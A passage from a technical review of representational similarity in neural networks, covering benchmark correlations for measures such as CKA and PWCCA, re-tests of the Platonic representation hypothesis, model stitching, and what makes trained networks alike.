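| CKA | 0.27, −0.06, 0.36 | 0.58, 0.48, 0.30 |
| Procrustes | 0.28, −0.14, 0.21 | 0.63, 0.40, 0.24 |
| PWCCA | −0.05, −0.33, −0.02 | 0.38, −0.32, 0.13 |
| Shared neighbours (Jaccard) | 0.28, 0.17, −0.11 | 0.42, 0.54, 0.36 |

By most measures, differences in representations correlate more strongly with differences in outputs than with differences in accuracy for the graph network and BERT. This pattern is less consistent for the ResNet18. None of the 24 measures has a correlation above 0.63 with the divergence between outputs in any of the three cases.

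The theory gives one reason not to expect a much stronger correlation with representational similarity. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, like KL, gives almost no weight to improbable labels, so it is below 0.0001 between models D and E at $\rho = 10$. The logit distance or the LLV distance might correlate better, but the benchmark includes neither.

PWCCA's negative correlation for BERT probably has a simpler cause, which is that the dataset has too few sentences for the number of dimensions. The sentiment dataset has 872 validation sentences, and BERT's last layer has 768 dimensions. After centring, the columns of each model's representation matrix span 768 of the 871 available dimensions, so the spans of any two models share at least 665 dimensions. At least 665 of the 768 canonical correlations are therefore exactly 1, whatever the two models compute.

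The benchmark has no overall winner. Across all six tests, CKA ranks first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs.

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* that measures of overall geometry best matched behavioural similarity between vision models. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of each of 19 networks for each of 20 datasets, and compared the classifiers' predictions in several ways, for instance by whether they confused the same classes. They then correlated these behavioural similarities with eight representational measures. The average correlation was 0.70 for Procrustes, 0.66 for CKA, 0.30 for linear regression from one network's activations to the other's, and 0.22 for CCA.

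These correlations look much stronger than those in ReSi, but the two studies were designed to answer different questions. Bo and colleagues included networks with random weights, and Procrustes separates trained from untrained networks very clearly. Much of its correlation with behaviour may come from that contrast, so 0.70 is not a good estimate of how well Procrustes would rank ten trained networks that differ only in their seed.

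CCA's low score is surprising because an ideal linear classifier gives the same predictions after any invertible linear map of its inputs. In practice, a classifier trained briefly on limited data relies mostly on high-variance directions, whereas CCA weights all directions equally. Bo and colleagues caution that a measure need not match behaviour exactly, since large networks can compute the same function in different ways.

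### Wider networks are more alike

Nielsen and colleagues (2025) measured how the LLV distance and a representational distance change with network width. The inputs were random points in the plane, and each label covered one angular slice of the plane and the slice opposite. The networks had three fully connected layers and two-dimensional embeddings. For each number of labels (4, 6, 10 or 18), the team trained 20 seeds at widths of 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256, and kept the networks with accuracy above 90%.

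With both four and six labels, the average LLV distance between networks and its spread fell as the networks became wider, and the representational distance fell too. The theorem connecting the two distances gives a guarantee only when the LLV distance is below 0.25, but the distances also rose and fell together well above that threshold. The representational distance grew more slowly than the bound allows, which suggests a tighter bound may exist.

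This is direct evidence that training can produce closer outputs and closer representations at the same time, using an output distance for which a theorem exists. One reason for caution is that wider networks may simply have learned the task better. With six labels, four of the 20 narrowest networks failed the accuracy threshold and none of the widest did.

Second, both distances use the same numbers, so some agreement between them is unsurprising. The representational distance, $d_{\text{SVD}}$, compares the vectors $L^\top f(x)$ of the two models, where the columns of $L$ are shifted unembeddings. The entries of these vectors are log-probabilities relative to the pivot label, so one can compute $d_{\text{SVD}}$ from the outputs alone. It is still informative about representations, because under the diversity condition these log-probabilities determine the embedding. The mCCA between the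 embeddings would be a more independent check.

### Do capable models converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. They took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models. For each item, they counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours in a vision model were also among its ten nearest in a language model. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models.

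A vision model and a language model have no shared labels, so nobody can compute an output distance between them. The hypothesis therefore links representational similarity to capability, which is further from the epsilon-delta claim than even a comparison of accuracies on the same task. It still matters because, if true, it would mean that training removes much of the freedom the theory allows.

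Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the test on 204 pairs of models and found two ways in which size alone raises the scores. The first is through width, the number of dimensions in a representation. Their language models had up to 8,192 dimensions, but the test used only 1,024 inputs. For unrelated Gaussian representations of that many inputs, the formula from Murphy and colleagues gives an ordinary CKA of about 0.67 when one has 8,192 dimensions and the other has 1,024, compared with 0.50 when both have 1,024.

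The second is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A 24-layer model and a 32-layer model give 768 pairs of layers, and the maximum of a set of noisy scores tends to increase with the number of scores.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled one model's inputs, recomputed the highest score over all pairs of layers, and repeated this many times. If $c$ is the 95th percentile of these chance scores, the calibrated version of an observed score $s$ is

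$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - c}{1 - c},\, 0\right).$$

For example, calibration turns a raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 into 0.17. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close together, but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

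In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) dispute what the surviving trend means. With 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1%, and they may be nearest only because the sample contains nothing closer. The researchers kept ten neighbours but searched larger collections. For one vision model and one language model, the share of common neighbours fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. In a large collection, the vision model might match a picture of a car with pictures of cars in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with captions about the same make. The share stayed stable when the number of neighbours instead grew in proportion to the collection.

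*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that this fall is at least partly an effect of scale, and proves that enlarging the collection while fixing the number of neighbours tests agreement at ever closer range. That is true, and 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level. But pairs of models of the same kind, such as two vision models, kept a stable score in the same larger collections. So agreement at close range is possible, and it was missing between the vision and language models. Koepke and colleagues also found that the link with capability weakens in the larger collection, and levels off for recent language models even in the original test.

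*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) questions a different part of the Aristotelian account. Shared neighbours are local and ignore distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so comparing the two measures changes two things at once. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, it finds the shortest network of links connecting all the inputs, and the score is the fraction of links two models share. After the same calibration, this score also generally rose with capability.

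The trend flattened when they also required the lengths of shared links to match. In their tolerant setting, a 5% difference in length lowers a shared link's weight only to 0.95. In the moderate setting it lowers the weight to 0.008, and in the strict one to practically zero. Few separately trained networks could match lengths that exactly, so the flat trend in the strict setting is weak evidence against convergence.

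None of these re-tests shows whether the representations are linearly related, because an invertible linear map can change both CKA and the nearest neighbours, as it does between models A and B. mCCA could not have shown this either, because there were only 1,024 inputs for thousands of dimensions. A closer test of the epsilon-delta claim would compare language models that share a vocabulary, use far more inputs than dimensions, and also measure the logit distance between the models.

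### Model stitching

Stitching tests whether the later layers of one network, the receiver, can use the representation of another, the sender. Researchers freeze both networks and train an adapter between them, often a linear map applied at each position of an image. If the stitched network is about as accurate as the receiver, they usually count the two representations as compatible.

Early results gave reason for doubt. *Model Stitching*, a 2022 workshop paper, extended the method to layers of different shapes and found that small image networks could reach high accuracy even when a late layer of one fed a much earlier layer of the other. Smith and colleagues then deliberately built cases in which the sender and receiver carry different information. In one, the sender was trained to recognise plain patches of colour and the receiver to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale. With an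 adapter trained to match each colour with a digit, the stitched network reached 100% accuracy, above the receiver's 99% on digits, even though none of the sender's input images contained a digit.

Smith and colleagues' results on larger networks vary with the layer. In one test, they replaced the sender with random noise, arranged in one cluster per class, and fed it into a network for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy was below 5% at the two earliest layers they tried, 96.6% at the third and 100% at all later ones, while the intact network gets 76% on real photographs. An ImageNet sender stitched to a network for birdsong reached 88% at the last layer but only 15% at the earliest. The birdsong network gets 78% on its own task.

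The likely explanation is that the sender's activations form well-separated clusters. If the centres of ten clusters don't fit in a space of fewer than nine dimensions, a linear map plus a shift can send them to any ten points. The adapter can then place each cluster in a region that the receiver assigns to one of its classes, regardless of why the inputs clustered as they did. In support of this, Smith and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they added noise that blurred the clusters, and that they could stitch a digit network to itself so that it labelled every 7 as an 8.

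Successful stitching is therefore poor evidence that two networks use the same information. The experiments depart from normal practice, since the adapter learned a task that the receiver had not been trained on. But Smith and colleagues also found the problem in a standard setting, with pictures in which either the colour or the digit was enough to identify the label. Networks that had learned to use only the colour were fully compatible with one that had learned to use only the digit.

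Part of the problem is that an adapter trained only to get the final answer right can produce activations unlike any that the receiver normally gets. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) shows that this can make a layer look more similar to a different layer than to itself. The paper recommends training the adapter to reproduce the receiver's own activations instead.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) finds this too strict, because it penalises differences that later layers ignore. As a compromise, it proposes training the stitched network to match the receiver's activations at every layer from the adapter to the last one before the output. It attributes the failures that Smith and colleagues found to the usual stitching method not checking each network's invariances, which are the changes to the input that the network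 ignores. For example, a network trained to recognise colour ignores a digit's shape, and one trained to recognise digits ignores their colour.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* uses a kernel measure of similarity related to CKA to bound the error after stitching. So similar representations imply that stitching will work, but the converse does not follow.

### Why trained networks resemble each other

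Training on the same inputs is not enough to make networks' representations similar, although shared data is the most obvious explanation for similarity. In one of ReSi's tests, Klabunde and colleagues trained networks on the same inputs with either correct or partly random labels. In another, they added artificial clues that revealed the label with varying reliability. For the ResNet18, CKA separated the groups perfectly in both tests, so networks trained on the same photographs learned clearly different representations when the labels or the useful clues differed. For BERT the separation was much weaker, with scores of 0.59 and 0.38 out of 1. BERT was pretrained on a large body of text, and fine-tuning may change it less than training from scratch changes a ResNet18.

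A shared starting point doesn't guarantee similar behaviour either. Ding and colleagues compared 100 BERT models that others had fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. The models performed similarly on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on sentences where relying on word overlap gives the wrong answer. Distances between their representations of ordinary sentences partly predicted these differences, with rank correlations of about 0.5. Comparing representations can therefore reveal a difference in behaviour that ordinary accuracy misses. Ding and colleagues don't report how close the models' full output distributions were, so a sensitive output distance might also have revealed the difference.

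Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, controlled the starting point more tightly by giving each student the same architecture and initial weights as its teacher in their main experiments. They compared these students with two kinds of control networks that also started from those weights. One kind learned from the data in a different order, and the other learned partly from a uniform distribution in place of the teacher's outputs. They trained more than 4,000 models for images, audio and text.

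Distillation often brought students' outputs only slightly closer to the teacher's than the controls' outputs were, and the effect varied between datasets. Where the effect was substantial, students' agreement with the teacher tended to increase more on its mistakes than on its correct answers. So a student's outputs may still differ from its teacher's even when the two share an architecture and initial weights and the student is trained to imitate the teacher. Because all the models in the main comparison shared their initial weights, the study can't show how much this contributes to similarity. It also compared only outputs, so it can't show whether hidden layers were more similar than outputs.

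Early training may matter more than the starting weights. In the linear networks of Grant and colleagues, the scale of the initial weights affected whether similarities between hidden representations came to reflect the task. None of the experiments described here isolates the effect of early training. Doing so would require comparing networks that differ from the start with networks that share their first few thousand training steps and then see different data.

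The evidence for capacity is stronger, because the width experiment varied capacity directly and measured an output distance. But that experiment used points in a plane and fully connected networks with at most 256 neurons per layer. The Platonic comparisons cover much larger models, but models from different families also differ in training data and design, so we can't attribute a trend across them to size alone.

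Task difficulty should matter too, since fewer representations can solve a task that requires more information. Almudévar and Ortega's stitching scores are consistent with this, as networks were at least as compatible on 20 broad groups of images as on the 100 classes within them. But both sets of scores come from the same frozen networks. Testing whether harder tasks make networks more alike would require training separate networks on the 20 groups and on the 100 classes, with the same images and architecture, and comparing the representations within each set.
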